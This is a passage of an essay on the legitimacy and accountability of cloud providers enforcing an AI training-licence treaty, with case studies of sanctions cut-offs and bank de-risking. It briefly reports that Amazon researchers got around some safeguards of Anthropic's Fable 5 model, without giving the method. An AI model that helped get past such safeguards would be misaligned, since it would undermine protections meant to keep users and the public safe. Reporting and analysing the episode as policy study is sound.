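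In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005), Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart gave the name *global administrative law* to the principles and procedures that make international regulators accountable. They saw regulation moving from national agencies to treaty bodies, networks of officials and private organisations, which often lacked the procedures that protect people against a national agency. Their standards are transparency, participation, reasoned decisions, legality and effective review.

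National law usually treats a private standard-setting body as a club, unless the state has explicitly delegated public power to it. Kingsbury and colleagues cautiously propose applying administrative law to some private bodies, because such bodies often have more power internationally, where there are few public institutions. Their most encouraging example is the World Anti-Doping Agency, which applies careful due process standards to athletes suspected of doping. These athletes can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which is also a private body.

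They list the denial of a required licence among the decisions that generally call for a prior hearing, specific reasons and the possibility of independent review. The case for reasons and review is nearly as strong when a hyperscaler turns away a laboratory that holds a licence. The hyperscaler has not denied the laboratory a licence, but a licence to train is not much use without the machines.

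States could justify lowering these standards for AI licensing by classifying it as a security matter, which they would almost certainly do. National legal systems often make such exceptions, and when Kingsbury and colleagues wrote, the UN Security Council gave people on its sanctions lists only minimal procedural protection. Kingsbury and colleagues leave open how far such exceptions should extend to international bodies.

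Another objection is that good procedure can make an unequal system look respectable and so help preserve it. Kingsbury and colleagues find it plausible that existing institutions entrench the dominance of rich countries, and they accept that most reforms then under discussion would mainly have helped people and companies in the global North. A well-resourced laboratory in London would probably make better use of an appeals procedure than one in Nairobi with fewer resources.

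*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds an intermediary to the usual model of regulation, between the rule-maker and those who must follow the rules. An example is an auditor who inspects factories for a government agency. Heim and colleagues use the same word for compute providers. In this model, the licensing authority is the regulator, the hyperscaler is the intermediary and the AI developer is the target.

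The model mainly explains how regulation works, but it also suggests what an intermediary needs to do the job properly. Regulators turn to intermediaries for what they lack, such as access to the target, technical expertise, independence or public trust. Hyperscalers have the access and the expertise. Their independence is more doubtful, because developers pay them and some also develop AI models themselves, which makes them targets of the same rules.

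Whoever sets up such a chain also has to guard against one member dominating another. A very large developer could pressure a provider that depends on its business. Providers would know more about training runs than the licensing authority, and could use that knowledge to steer it towards rules that suit them. A government could press a provider to make refusals that the government would rather not make in its own name.

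*Enriching the RIT framework* emphasises how, and by whom, intermediaries are selected. Selection is a weak point for AI licences. A regulator that loses confidence in an auditing firm can usually accredit a different one, but a licensing authority has to work with whoever owns the machines, and it cannot easily replace a company like Microsoft.

### The argument against delegation

Critics of the arrangement could put their case like this:

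1. People subject to coercive public power must be able to hold whoever exercises it to account.
2. A firm that refuses computing power under a treaty exercises coercive public power.
3. Shareholders and home governments control these firms, and the customers they refuse cannot hold them to account.
4. Therefore the firms' power is illegitimate.

The demand for accountability looks too strong as it stands. A consulate can refuse a visa to a traveller who has no vote in the country and often no appeal, yet few people conclude that border control is illegitimate. Even philosophers who think that coercion creates duties across borders disagree about what those duties are. *Global Justice in a Globalizing World* argues that the global order is coercive and must therefore ensure that everyone can secure basic capacities, which require things like food, shelter and health care. That duty, though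 large, would not give the laboratory anyone to complain to.

A more modest version is easier to defend. People under coercive public power should have some effective way to contest its use against them, even if they have no control over those who use it. By this standard, the visa applicant's treatment seems harder to justify than before, and an unexplained refusal by a hyperscaler clearly fails.

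One could argue that catastrophic risk justifies a lower standard. Buchanan and Keohane allow for something like this. An institution that fails one or two of their criteria might still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, if doing without it would be grim enough, and if there is reason to believe it has the resources and political will to correct its faults. A person who fears that one training run could help somebody build a biological weapon will readily agree that doing without enforcement would be grim.

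The other conditions are harder to meet. A feasible alternative exists if an outside reviewer could check refusals while the run stayed paused, and an institution that will not hear complaints shows little willingness to correct itself. The danger is a good reason to stop a suspicious run quickly, but a poor reason to refuse to find out afterwards whether the run was dangerous, or to turn away a laboratory whose run the authority has already examined and approved.

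Refusing an unlicensed customer would be coercive, because the treaty would have states threaten every provider with penalties for serving that customer, and so the law would close the whole market to it. A hyperscaler could reply that it governs nobody and has only declined to sell, but this would be a good reply only if it were acting alone and the customer could go elsewhere. It is less clear whether wrongly refusing a licence holder is coercive. A laboratory with a licence has only suffered bad service if other providers are willing to serve it, but it is much closer to an unlicensed customer's position if fear of the same penalties makes them all refuse.

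The hyperscaler could also object that states still make the real decision. That is true if the firm makes only a ministerial check. The authority then holds the coercive public power, and critics should direct their argument at the authority. But if the firm has discretion, it makes part of the decision, whatever its role is called in the treaty. The objection therefore depends on how much judgement firms would use in practice.

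Shareholders elect a cloud firm's board, and its home government can tax, regulate or prosecute it, but the firm can also be accountable to others. Athletes do not control the World Anti-Doping Agency, yet they can appeal to an arbitrator when it pursues them. States could write a similar right of appeal into an AI treaty, so that customers could hold cloud firms to account.

Control by a democratic home government, which supporters might also cite, is a form of public accountability for an American customer of an American firm. A foreign customer has much less reason to be reassured by it, just as a poor borrower might not have been reassured by the World Bank's accountability to its donors.

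The argument is a good one against letting firms refuse customers at their own discretion with no outside review, but it does not show that firms must never enforce a treaty licence. States could answer it by removing the discretion or adding the review. A treaty that did neither would have a weak claim to legitimacy, even if every member state were a democracy.

### A customer in a state outside the treaty

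Suppose a laboratory's country has not joined the treaty. Its government took no part in writing the rules, and its citizens could not vote anyone out over them. American hyperscalers still refuse to serve the laboratory, because American law applies the treaty to every customer.

Scharpf describes the general problem as a mismatch between those who govern and those affected. His example is the German central bank, whose interest rate decisions could raise unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised them. The outside laboratory is in much the same position. It may benefit, since a catastrophe prevented in one country might have spread to others, but it had no say in whether the benefit justified the burden.

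Member states can fairly reply that the machines are theirs. A country has no general right to rent another country's data centres, and it remained free to stay out of the arrangement. In *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Lefkowitz (2016) discusses the philosopher Thomas Christiano's idea of a fair association of democratic states, and regards states' moral discretion over whether to enter agreements as its true advantage over global democracy. That discretion is worth less if staying out means losing access to nearly all the advanced chips for rent, because the members' own rules would have made the freedom they rely on in their defence hard to exercise.

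International practice suggests that outsiders can have a right to be heard without having a right to vote. In the *Shrimp-Turtle* case of 1998, the WTO's appeal body considered American restrictions on imported shrimp, which were meant to protect sea turtles. It objected that the United States had given the exporting countries no "formal opportunity to be heard, or to respond to any arguments", but it did not say that the United States needed their consent. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, went further and let even non-members comment before it listed them as uncooperative.

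Neither precedent settles the AI case. The countries in *Shrimp-Turtle* could rely on trade rules that the United States had also accepted, and trade agreements have exceptions for national security. The Task Force listed whole jurisdictions and heard from their governments, which is different from hearing from a company. Still, the precedents suggest a reasonable minimum. The members should let outside laboratories apply for a licence, tell them why an application failed, and hear from their government before excluding the whole country. Excluding every laboratory in a non-member country, however safe the laboratory's plans, would be hard to defend as a safety measure and would look more like a way of forcing the country to join.

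### A customer whose government voted for the rules

The laboratory of 60 people seems to have a weaker complaint, because its government joined the treaty. Scharpf recalls a maxim of Roman law that a person who has consented to something cannot claim damages for it. If the government is democratic and voted for every provision, the maxim would have some force against a decision by the authority to reject the laboratory's application under those rules. The laboratory could say that it lost the political argument at home, but so have many people who have to obey laws they dislike.

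However, the vote may do less to make the arrangement legitimate than it appears to. Lefkowitz argues that, on Christiano's theory, a law is illegitimate if states have equal votes but unequal stakes in it. A country with dozens of AI laboratories has far more at stake in licensing rules than one with none, and might have been outvoted on the details if its government had objected.

The authority approved this laboratory, but two hyperscalers still refused to serve it. The laboratory's government voted for a rule that lets licence holders train models, and that rule does not require the refusals. The laboratory can therefore cite its government's consent when it complains that the firms have frustrated a decision that democratic states made together.

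The government's vote does not give the laboratory a remedy either. Under the Security Council's early sanctions procedure, people who wanted to come off the list had to persuade a national government to take up their case. Kingsbury and colleagues called this highly problematic, because the people listed had no procedural rights of their own. A small laboratory would likewise depend on its government, which might not spend much effort on the case if it had many other things to ask of Washington.

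The two customers therefore differ most when they object to the rules themselves, which the outsider never had a chance to influence. If a provider misread the register or confused one company with another, their complaints are almost the same, because a vote for the treaty does not justify a clerical mistake. Both customers would need someone other than the provider who can check the file and correct it.

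## How much judgement the firm exercises

A reviewer can correct a clerical mistake fairly easily by comparing the file with the register. It is harder to correct a judgement that the customer disputes when the firm got every fact right. The more such judgements a treaty leaves to the firm, the more power it has to decide whether to stop a training run.

In a *ministerial check*, an employee looks up whether a licence number is on the register, or whether the licence has expired. Employees of rival companies who do this properly will get the same answer. If their answers differ, anyone who can read the register can see who made a mistake. When a rule gives them *discretion*, they may properly reach different answers. For example, if the rule tells providers to refuse customers who pose an unacceptable risk, Amazon may accept a laboratory that Google turns away without either breaking the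 rule.

In many licence-check decisions, the rule has a right answer, but the firm has to work it out from vague wording or incomplete facts. The laboratory is bound by the firm's answer until somebody corrects it, and it may have reserved its chips for only 90 days. This is true even though a lawyer might not call the firm's judgement discretion, since a court could later find that the firm got it wrong. The firm's power therefore depends on the wording of the rule and on who can correct the firm's reading, and how fast.

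Using ministerial checks for everything would make refusals predictable, but it would also help evaders, who can plan around an exact limit. It could hurt honest customers too. If a clerk has mistyped a laboratory's name, a provider with no discretion must refuse the laboratory even when it can see that this is the right customer. With a little discretion, the provider could telephone the authority and ask.

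### Where judgement enters a licence check

A provider may first have to decide who owns the customer. If a treaty barred providers from serving any company mostly owned by investors from a certain country, Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, could be hard to classify. The Russian state oil company Rosneft and a consortium called Kesani each own 49.13 per cent of it, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*. Kesani in turn belongs to a Russian investment firm and a subsidiary of the Italian Mareterra group.

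Providers applying the same rule could assess Nayara in three ways. One that counted only Rosneft's stake would find that Russians own slightly less than half of the company. One that added the Russian firm's share of Kesani would get a total above half if that share were as little as 2 per cent. A third might ask who controls Nayara. Rosneft says it does not, because an independent board manages the company.

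A provider may also have to decide whether linked jobs form one run, which it cannot tell from the bill. Suppose the threshold is 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, as in the earlier illustration, and a laboratory runs two jobs of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a month apart. If the second job continues training the model from the first, the two jobs form one run of 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the laboratory needs a licence. If the second job starts from scratch, the laboratory does not need one. If the second job trains a new model on text that the first model wrote, the answer depends on what the treaty's drafters meant by a run, and they may not have considered this case.

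A licensee can also drift outside the terms of its licence. A laboratory with permission to train a model for chemistry might add a lot of code to its data halfway through, because code seems to improve the model's reasoning. Or it might repeat a week of work after a hardware failure and finish 5 per cent over its limit. The provider could probably detect the overrun but not the change of data. If it learned of either, it would have to decide whether the departure was serious enough to stop a run that may already have cost tens of millions of dollars.

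Finally, the provider may be subject to conflicting laws. One state forbids it to serve the customer, while a court in another state may require it to honour its contract.

A licensing authority could take over much of this work. It could examine the owners before issuing the licence, define a run as all the training that goes into one model, and set a margin for repeated work. The provider would then only have to look up the answers, although it would still need the customer to disclose which jobs belonged together. The authority could not resolve conflicts between laws, because it has no power to tell another state's courts which law to apply. Nayara faced both conflicting laws and a vague rule in the summer of 2025.

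### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

On 18 July 2025 the European Union adopted a new package of sanctions against Russia. The EU listed Nayara, citing Rosneft's stake in the company and the refinery's exports of products made from Russian oil (Christakis, *When Governments Pull the Plug*, 2025). Listing freezes a company's assets within the EU's jurisdiction and forbids those bound by EU law to make "funds or economic resources" available to the company.

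Checking that Nayara was on the list was ministerial, but deciding whether the ban covered an email account took judgement. The regulation defines economic resources as assets of every kind, other than funds, that can be used to obtain funds, goods or services. A lorry clearly qualifies. An email account is harder to sell, but a company would struggle to sell its products without one. The European Commission's guidance is that labour and services "can be considered as economic resources", without specifying when.

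Microsoft also had to decide whether the regulation applied to it. Under Article 17, the regulation binds EU citizens, companies formed under the law of a member state, and any company for business it does at least partly in the EU. Nayara bought its services from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, whose parent is American. Whether any of that business took place in the EU could depend on where a support engineer sat or which company ran a server, and Nayara had no way of knowing either.

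Within days of the listing, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email, Teams messaging and other services. Nayara complained that Microsoft had acted on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, without notice, consultation or recourse, and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It also said that Microsoft was blocking the company's access to its own data. Nayara turned to an Indian provider, Rediff, so that its employees could communicate, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*.

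Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court, which issued notice to Microsoft on Monday 28 July. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* reports that Microsoft restored the services at 10 a.m. that Wednesday, before the hearing. Microsoft said only that it was in discussions with the EU about continuity of service.

In *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation India Pvt Ltd & Anr*, Justice Kaurav (2025) never decided whether Microsoft had read the sanctions correctly. He recorded that the services were back, closed the case, let Nayara file again if it needed to, and left open "all rights and contentions of the parties". A week later Kaurav (2025) changed the order to let Nayara send its grievances to Microsoft, which was to address them. Nayara's statement that the court had decided in its favour, carried in WorldECR's *Indian court rules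 for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025), goes well beyond what he ordered.

Microsoft interpreted the rule and apparently also reversed the result. The EU could have corrected Microsoft's reading by publishing guidance on the case or issuing a licence, but Christakis found no public order to cut Nayara off or restore it, and no published licence or letter of comfort. He thinks some part of Microsoft in Europe, or some operation involving European staff, was probably being careful. When a multinational shares support and code across borders, the simplest way to avoid a violation can be to suspend the customer everywhere and then look for a lawful way to serve it.

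Microsoft reversed its decision only twelve days after the EU adopted the sanctions. It may have done so because the EU reassured it, because a judge was about to ask questions, or because its lawyers found a way to serve Nayara without using anyone in Europe. Nobody outside the discussions can tell which, so the next sanctioned customer can learn very little from the case about what to ask for or what argument would work.

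The same would be true of an AI treaty that forbade providers to "assist" unlicensed training. A provider would have to decide whether it could still answer a support call from a laboratory whose licence had lapsed, or let the laboratory download its half-trained model. If the provider settled this privately with one government, other laboratories would not know what had been decided.

### The same listing and a different supplier

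Nayara also used business software from the Indian subsidiary of SAP, a German company. On 24 July 2025 SAP India emailed Nayara that its licence had become inactive because of an "export issue". In another email that day it gave EU sanctions as the reason. Nayara sued. Justice Bansal heard the case in September and set out each side's reading of the regulation in *Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited & Anr* (2025).

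Nayara argued that two Indian companies had signed a contract under Indian law for services in India, so EU sanctions did not apply. SAP India replied that its parent's employees in Germany did part of the work, which made it business with Europe. It also relied on Article 15a, under which EU companies must use their "best efforts" to ensure that subsidiaries abroad do not undermine the sanctions. Article 15a puts that duty on the German parent and does not define how much effort it requires. But SAP's lawyers told the court that its officials could go to jail in Germany if it restored the services, so it is hard to blame the company for reading the rule cautiously.

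The contract also supported SAP, because it excluded liability if export laws prevented SAP from delivering and defined those laws to include any country's trade sanctions. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) describes an Indian ruling that foreign sanctions do not become enforceable in India merely because they exist. The court nevertheless accepted a bank's refusal to serve a customer, partly because the contract required compliance with sanctions. A provider can therefore settle some conflicts of law in its own favour by writing a foreign rule into the contract.

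Bansal refused to order SAP to restore the services without first seeing its written reply. He said at the hearing that it was "not a straightforward issue", according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*. Nayara had told him that it could not issue invoices under India's new sales tax without an update from SAP, but SAP said it had not released one to anyone. Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP* reported that the court was due to hear the petition on 16 March 2026, almost eight months after the emails.

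Nayara was on the same list in both cases, but it got its email back from Microsoft within days and was still waiting for SAP the following spring. The two suppliers may both have read the law correctly, since SAP's German parent is plainly bound by it and Microsoft's American parent is not. But Nayara could hardly have predicted the difference, even though the regulation is public.

### Three other cut-offs

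Amsterdam Trade Bank had less time than Nayara. It belonged to Russia's Alfa Bank, which the United States and Britain sanctioned in 2022. The EU had not directly sanctioned the Dutch bank, but Christakis describes how Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS blocked its accounts and many of its digital suppliers indicated that they could not keep serving it. It went bankrupt that April, although it was solvent.

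Each of those firms had to judge what sanctions on the parent meant for the subsidiary. American or British officials could perhaps have helped with a licence or a clear statement, and a court could have reviewed each refusal separately. But a bank needs all its essential suppliers at once, so correcting one supplier's interpretation of the sanctions would not have kept the bank open. A laboratory that loses its compute provider, its bank and its security software in the same week would be in similar trouble, even if two of the three suppliers had misjudged what the rules required.

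Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, had a much clearer way to resolve the problem. In October 2019 it announced that it would shut off its online services for the whole of Venezuela to comply with an American executive order. After discussions with the US government, it obtained a licence and restored them. Adobe had interpreted the order, and the government that issued it provided a correction Adobe could rely on. That correction still took weeks, and it depended on a very large company wanting to keep the business. An individual designer in Caracas would have struggled to get the same licence.

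The third episode, involving the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, is disputed. President Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. That May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and had moved to a Swiss provider. JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped serving the court.

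A Microsoft spokesperson had earlier described contact with the court throughout "the process that led to excluding the sanctioned official from Microsoft services", according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. That statement and the denial may both be true, because Microsoft could have kept serving the court while one official lost his account. Neither Microsoft nor the court has explained who closed the account, or whether Microsoft asked for the closure.

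Heise online also relays a German press report that Microsoft's lawyers later argued that the company only provides a technical platform and that customers must decide which employees may use it. The court would then make that judgement instead of Microsoft, even though the sanctions had not changed. This might be a sensible reading, but it came too late for Khan, who needed it in the spring. People who work with the court are still unsure what the ban on "providing services" covers, and violations can bring up to twenty years in prison.

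A hyperscaler could make a similar argument under an AI treaty. If it rents a large cluster to a university, it might say that the university must check the licences because the university decides which laboratory uses the machines. The university would then become the enforcer, probably with less legal help than the hyperscaler has.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used a vague export control directly against Anthropic, an AI developer. The case is unusually well documented, and it shows what a firm does when it has a few hours to apply a restriction it has never seen before. It differs from a cloud firm enforcing a treaty because Anthropic was a model developer, the models had already finished training, and nobody was checking licences for training runs.

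Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use Mythos. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computing power to it, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told the government.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports differing accounts of the next day, 12 June. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Both accounts could be true, since the 90 minutes might have begun after a long argument.

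Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the Commerce Department's formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The order required a licence before any foreign national could access the models, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. By about ten that evening, both models were offline for everyone, including Americans.

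Anthropic's reason, given later in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time. It had also received a warning of civil and criminal penalties (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that the company could have cut access much more narrowly if it had collected nationality data, which it had not done because of its approach to privacy.

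The order affected customers well beyond the group it named. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies that had built Fable into their software might lose service even if all their users were American. The law firm advised them to look for hidden connections, since a sales tool or coding program might send requests to the model without its users knowing. Anthropic's other models remained available, so many customers could switch, though some would have had to test the substitute first.

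A compute provider enforcing training licences would be better placed than Anthropic was. It would have a handful of very large customers, already identified through its KYC checks, so it could cut off one unlicensed laboratory without also cutting off thousands of lawful customers. But a rule about nationality could still be hard to apply within a single customer. If a treaty barred nationals of some country from taking part in advanced training, the provider would have to ask who had passwords to the cluster, or else refuse any laboratory that employed foreigners.

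### Who could have corrected the order

The government had made a large interpretive decision before Anthropic made any. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes three things that such an export control might cover. It might cover only the model's weights, the numbers that would let somebody run a copy of the model. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so this control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. It might instead cover particular dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack, or any use of the running model, which is how Anthropic described the order.

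The broad reading was doubtful because export controls had not traditionally applied to the remote use of American software, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the Commerce Department had itself treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence users from certain countries, but applied it to foreigners from every country. The doubt about remote use would also affect a rule against renting out chips, since renters use the chips remotely.

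Anthropic could have tested the broad reading by leaving the models on and going to court, but the threatened penalties would have made losing very expensive. It could also have asked the Commerce Department to confirm a narrower reading. Its staff flew to Washington that weekend, and by the following Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse.

Whether Anthropic refused too many customers depends on what the government wanted. As written, the order did not target any of the Americans who lost access. But Smith told Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, that officials had meant to take Fable off the market altogether and used the export rules because Anthropic would not do it voluntarily. If he is right, the government intended the models to be switched off for everyone, and the order mentioned foreigners only because export law required it. A firm would struggle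 to apply a rule narrowly when the officials behind it want a broader one than they wrote.

The Commerce Department was the only body that could lift the order quickly. It had issued the order through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs an export licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular buyers in China, but never one this broad. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had assessed the risk itself.

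Outsiders did not know how to get the decision changed. On 18 June four House members from both parties wrote to the Commerce Secretary. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they asked what evidence the department had, what would persuade it to restore access, and who in the administration would decide. A customer filed a lawsuit on 23 June. The dispute ended a week later, before a judge or Congress had settled the legal question.

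The department let more than 100 American organisations back onto Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned for users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order, though customers using it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services had to wait until Anthropic could enable it there. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed, as a condition, to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for its models and report malicious activity. The department kept the power to reimpose the controls.

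Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. This was a real safety improvement, although the company maintained that much weaker models could do everything in the report. The models came back by agreement, but the government never explained whether it still thought that a foreigner typing a question to an AI model was receiving an export. The next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

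Anthropic was at least in a strong position to negotiate. Investors valued it at close to a trillion dollars, and its chief executive could reach officials by telephone over a weekend. Nayara also had leverage, because it accounted for about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity and the Indian government publicly rejected the sanctions. A laboratory of 60 people would have less leverage and would have to send an email and wait for a reply.

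### Would clearer rules be enough?

Smith complained in July 2026 that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", and that businesses could not plan without rules. He thought the government had been right to act on an urgent cybersecurity risk, but that an export control was the only tool it had. A few weeks after the Anthropic order, officials had pressed OpenAI to release its new GPT-5.6 models only to partners they had vetted. They had published no standard for choosing which models to restrict or for deciding who counted as a trusted partner.

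The complaint is fair, and Nayara could have made much the same one about Microsoft a year earlier, because Microsoft had not published its reading of the EU sanctions or explained what changed its mind. A hyperscaler that wants governments to disclose their criteria can reasonably expect its customers to ask the same of it.

Publishing the rules of an AI treaty would make many refusals easier to predict, especially if the authority settled ownership and the size of the run before issuing a licence. But published rules did not settle the dispute between Nayara and SAP, which were quoting the same regulation to each other. They needed a body that could rule on how it applied to an Indian subsidiary of a German company. The private company in the FCC case had to ask the regulator whenever a rule was unclear. A compute provider could have the same duty, with a deadline for the authority's answer.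 If two states gave conflicting answers, though, the provider would still have to choose which to follow.

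## Why firms refuse customers who are entitled to service

A compute provider may be quite sure that the treaty lets it serve a customer and still refuse. Refusing loses it one customer's business, while serving the wrong customer could bring a huge penalty. Over-compliance can therefore be a rational business decision when the penalty, multiplied by the chance of incurring it, exceeds the profit from serving the customer.

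### The provider's sum

Suppose a provider would earn a margin *m* from a customer and would spend *k* on checking it. There is a probability *q* that serving the customer turns out to break the rules, in which case the provider pays a penalty *F*. A provider that cares only about its expected profit will serve the customer only if

*m* > *k* + *q* × *F*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the margin is $2 million, checking costs nothing, the chance of a breach is 0.5 per cent and the penalty is $500 million. The expected penalty is $2.5 million, which is more than the margin, so the provider refuses the customer, even though 199 out of every 200 such customers would have done nothing wrong. If the provider accepted all 200, it would earn $400 million but could expect to pay one penalty of $500 million, for a net loss of $100 million.

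The provider considers only its own margin, even though the laboratory might lose far more than $2 million if it cannot train its model. This may be tolerable when customers have no licence, since the treaty is supposed to make providers afraid of serving them, but not when the authority has already approved their runs.

A surcharge of about $500,000 is a poor alternative to refusing the customer. Few laboratories would object to it on a run costing tens of millions, but customers with something to hide will be the most willing to pay, which raises *q*. A surcharge also does nothing for an employee who could go to prison, as SAP's lawyers said its officials might in the Nayara case.

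In practice nobody knows *q*, so someone in the compliance department has to guess it. They have little reason to guess low, because approving a customer who later breaks the rules could end their career, while hardly anyone will notice if they turn away an honest one.

### Small and foreign customers go first

If a breach carries a $500 million penalty, a provider can expect to profit from a customer worth $2 million only if the chance of a breach is below 0.4 per cent. For a customer worth $20 million, the limit is 4 per cent. The provider may therefore drop the small customer and keep a large one that is several times as risky.

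The cost of checking widens the gap. Suppose a $300,000 investigation of a customer's owners and plans would cut the chance of a breach from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. The expected penalty would fall to $500,000, and the total cost of serving the customer to $800,000. The firm would now have reason to accept the customer worth $2 million, but not an equally honest one worth $500,000, because the investigation costs the same for both.

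Foreign customers are often harder to investigate because their company records may be in another language or closed to the public. Suppose the investigation costs $900,000 and reduces the risk only to 0.3 per cent, which leaves an expected loss of $1.5 million. Serving the customer then costs $2.4 million on average, and the provider refuses a foreign laboratory even though it accepts a domestic one that offers the same margin. When a firm cannot check at all, it may cut off everybody, as Anthropic did when it could not verify its users' nationality.

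A penalty for wrongful refusal would change the sum. Call this penalty *W*, and let *p* be the chance that a lawful customer can prove that the provider refused it wrongly. The provider now serves the customer if

*m* + (1 − *q*) × *p* × *W* > *k* + *q* × *F*

In the first example, refusing the customer was worth $500,000 more to the provider than accepting it. If one wronged customer in ten could prove its case, a penalty of just over $5 million would make accepting the better choice. If only one in a hundred could, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million. Customers can rarely prove anything about an unexplained refusal, so a modest penalty combined with a duty to explain might do more than a large penalty alone. Raising both penalties without limit would be risky, because a provider that could be ruined by either decision might stop renting out large clusters.

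### Barclays and Dahabshiil

Banks have faced a similar calculation for decades. They must look for money laundering and terrorist financing among their customers, and regulators can fine them heavily for missing it. Many have responded by *de-risking*, which means dropping whole classes of customers instead of judging each one's risk.

Dahabshiil, a money transfer firm that specialises in Africa and especially Somalia, had banked with Barclays for 15 years. *Barclays loses High Court battle on remittance closures* (FinTech Futures) reports that Somalia had no functioning banking system and that emigrants sent home about $1.2 billion a year, around a third of the country's GDP. In May 2013, after an internal review, Barclays gave about 250 business customers 60 days' notice that it would close their accounts. Britain has since lengthened the notice that banks must generally give. FinTech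 Futures says about 80 of the 250 customers were money transfer companies, but *Barclays Settles Dispute With Money Transfer Company Dahabshiil* (Colchester, 2014) says practically all of them were.

Barclays' stated reasons closely match the model. It said that some remitters lacked the checks to spot criminal activity, and that if criminals used its accounts it could be "potentially fined" hundreds of millions, as other banks had been. But Wolters Kluwer's *United Kingdom* notes that Barclays had no specific concerns about Dahabshiil or the other firms that sued alongside it.

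Dahabshiil had no general right to a bank account, so it turned to competition law, claiming that Barclays was abusing a dominant position contrary to the Competition Act 1998 and the equivalent European rule. It presented evidence that Barclays had around 70 per cent of the market for banking services to British remitters. Barclays chose not to rebut this, presumably for tactical reasons, and the judge held that against the bank.

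On 5 November 2013, Mr Justice Henderson ordered Barclays to keep serving Dahabshiil until the trial. According to Brick Court Chambers' *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays* (2013), he found a serious issue to be tried on the market and on dominance, and left the alleged abuse and Barclays's justification to be decided at trial. He granted the order largely because no other bank would take the claimants, so they would have had to stop trading before the trial, while Barclays would lose little by waiting. City A.M.'s *Somali transfer firm wins right to keep banking with Barclays* reported that Barclays failed to get permission to appeal.

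The two companies settled in April 2014, before the trial, and agreed on a transition period for Dahabshiil to leave Barclays and make other arrangements. No money changed hands, according to Colchester's source. Martin Arnold reported in the *Financial Times* that Barclays would keep the account open until Dahabshiil found another bank.

Dahabshiil gained time, but no court decided whether fear of fines entitles a dominant bank to drop a customer it has no complaint about. The 60-person laboratory would also find it difficult to get a similar order. Dahabshiil was an existing customer with no alternative, whereas two hyperscalers never accepted the laboratory and a third is still willing to serve it. Earlier in 2013, the High Court had refused such an order to Arriva, a coach company that had lost its access to Luton Airport, partly because money could make up for its losses and it had not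 shown that it would go out of business before the trial.

Wealth and a long relationship do not always protect a customer. Wafic Saïd, a billionaire philanthropist, had been with Barclays for more than 40 years when it gave notice that it would close accounts connected with him, including those of an English charity, the Saïd Foundation. He sued under data protection law and settled, and Barclays apologised for the way it had ended the relationship (Carter-Ruck, *The Risks of De-Risking*, 2016). Their joint statement confirmed that the decision "was not based on any wrongdoing" in the activity on the accounts (5RB, *Wafic Said v Barclays Bank PLC Agreed Statement*, 2016).

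### Counting the lost accounts

Nobody keeps a register of accounts that banks closed without good reason, so the best figures concern *correspondent banking*, in which one bank holds an account for a foreign bank and makes payments on its behalf. A small bank in Tonga, for example, needs a correspondent to send or receive US dollars.

The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks, counted these relationships from messages on SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. The number fell by about 30 per cent worldwide between 2011 and 2022, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023). Over the same period the number of payments rose by 61 per cent and their value by 37 per cent, so banks were not leaving for lack of demand. The breakdown by CPMI (2023) shows how unevenly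 the losses fell:

| Region sending the payments | Change in relationships, 2011–2022 | Relationships left in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Melanesia | −62.6% | 564 |
| Polynesia | −54.0% | 292 |
| Caribbean | −52.1% | 1,596 |
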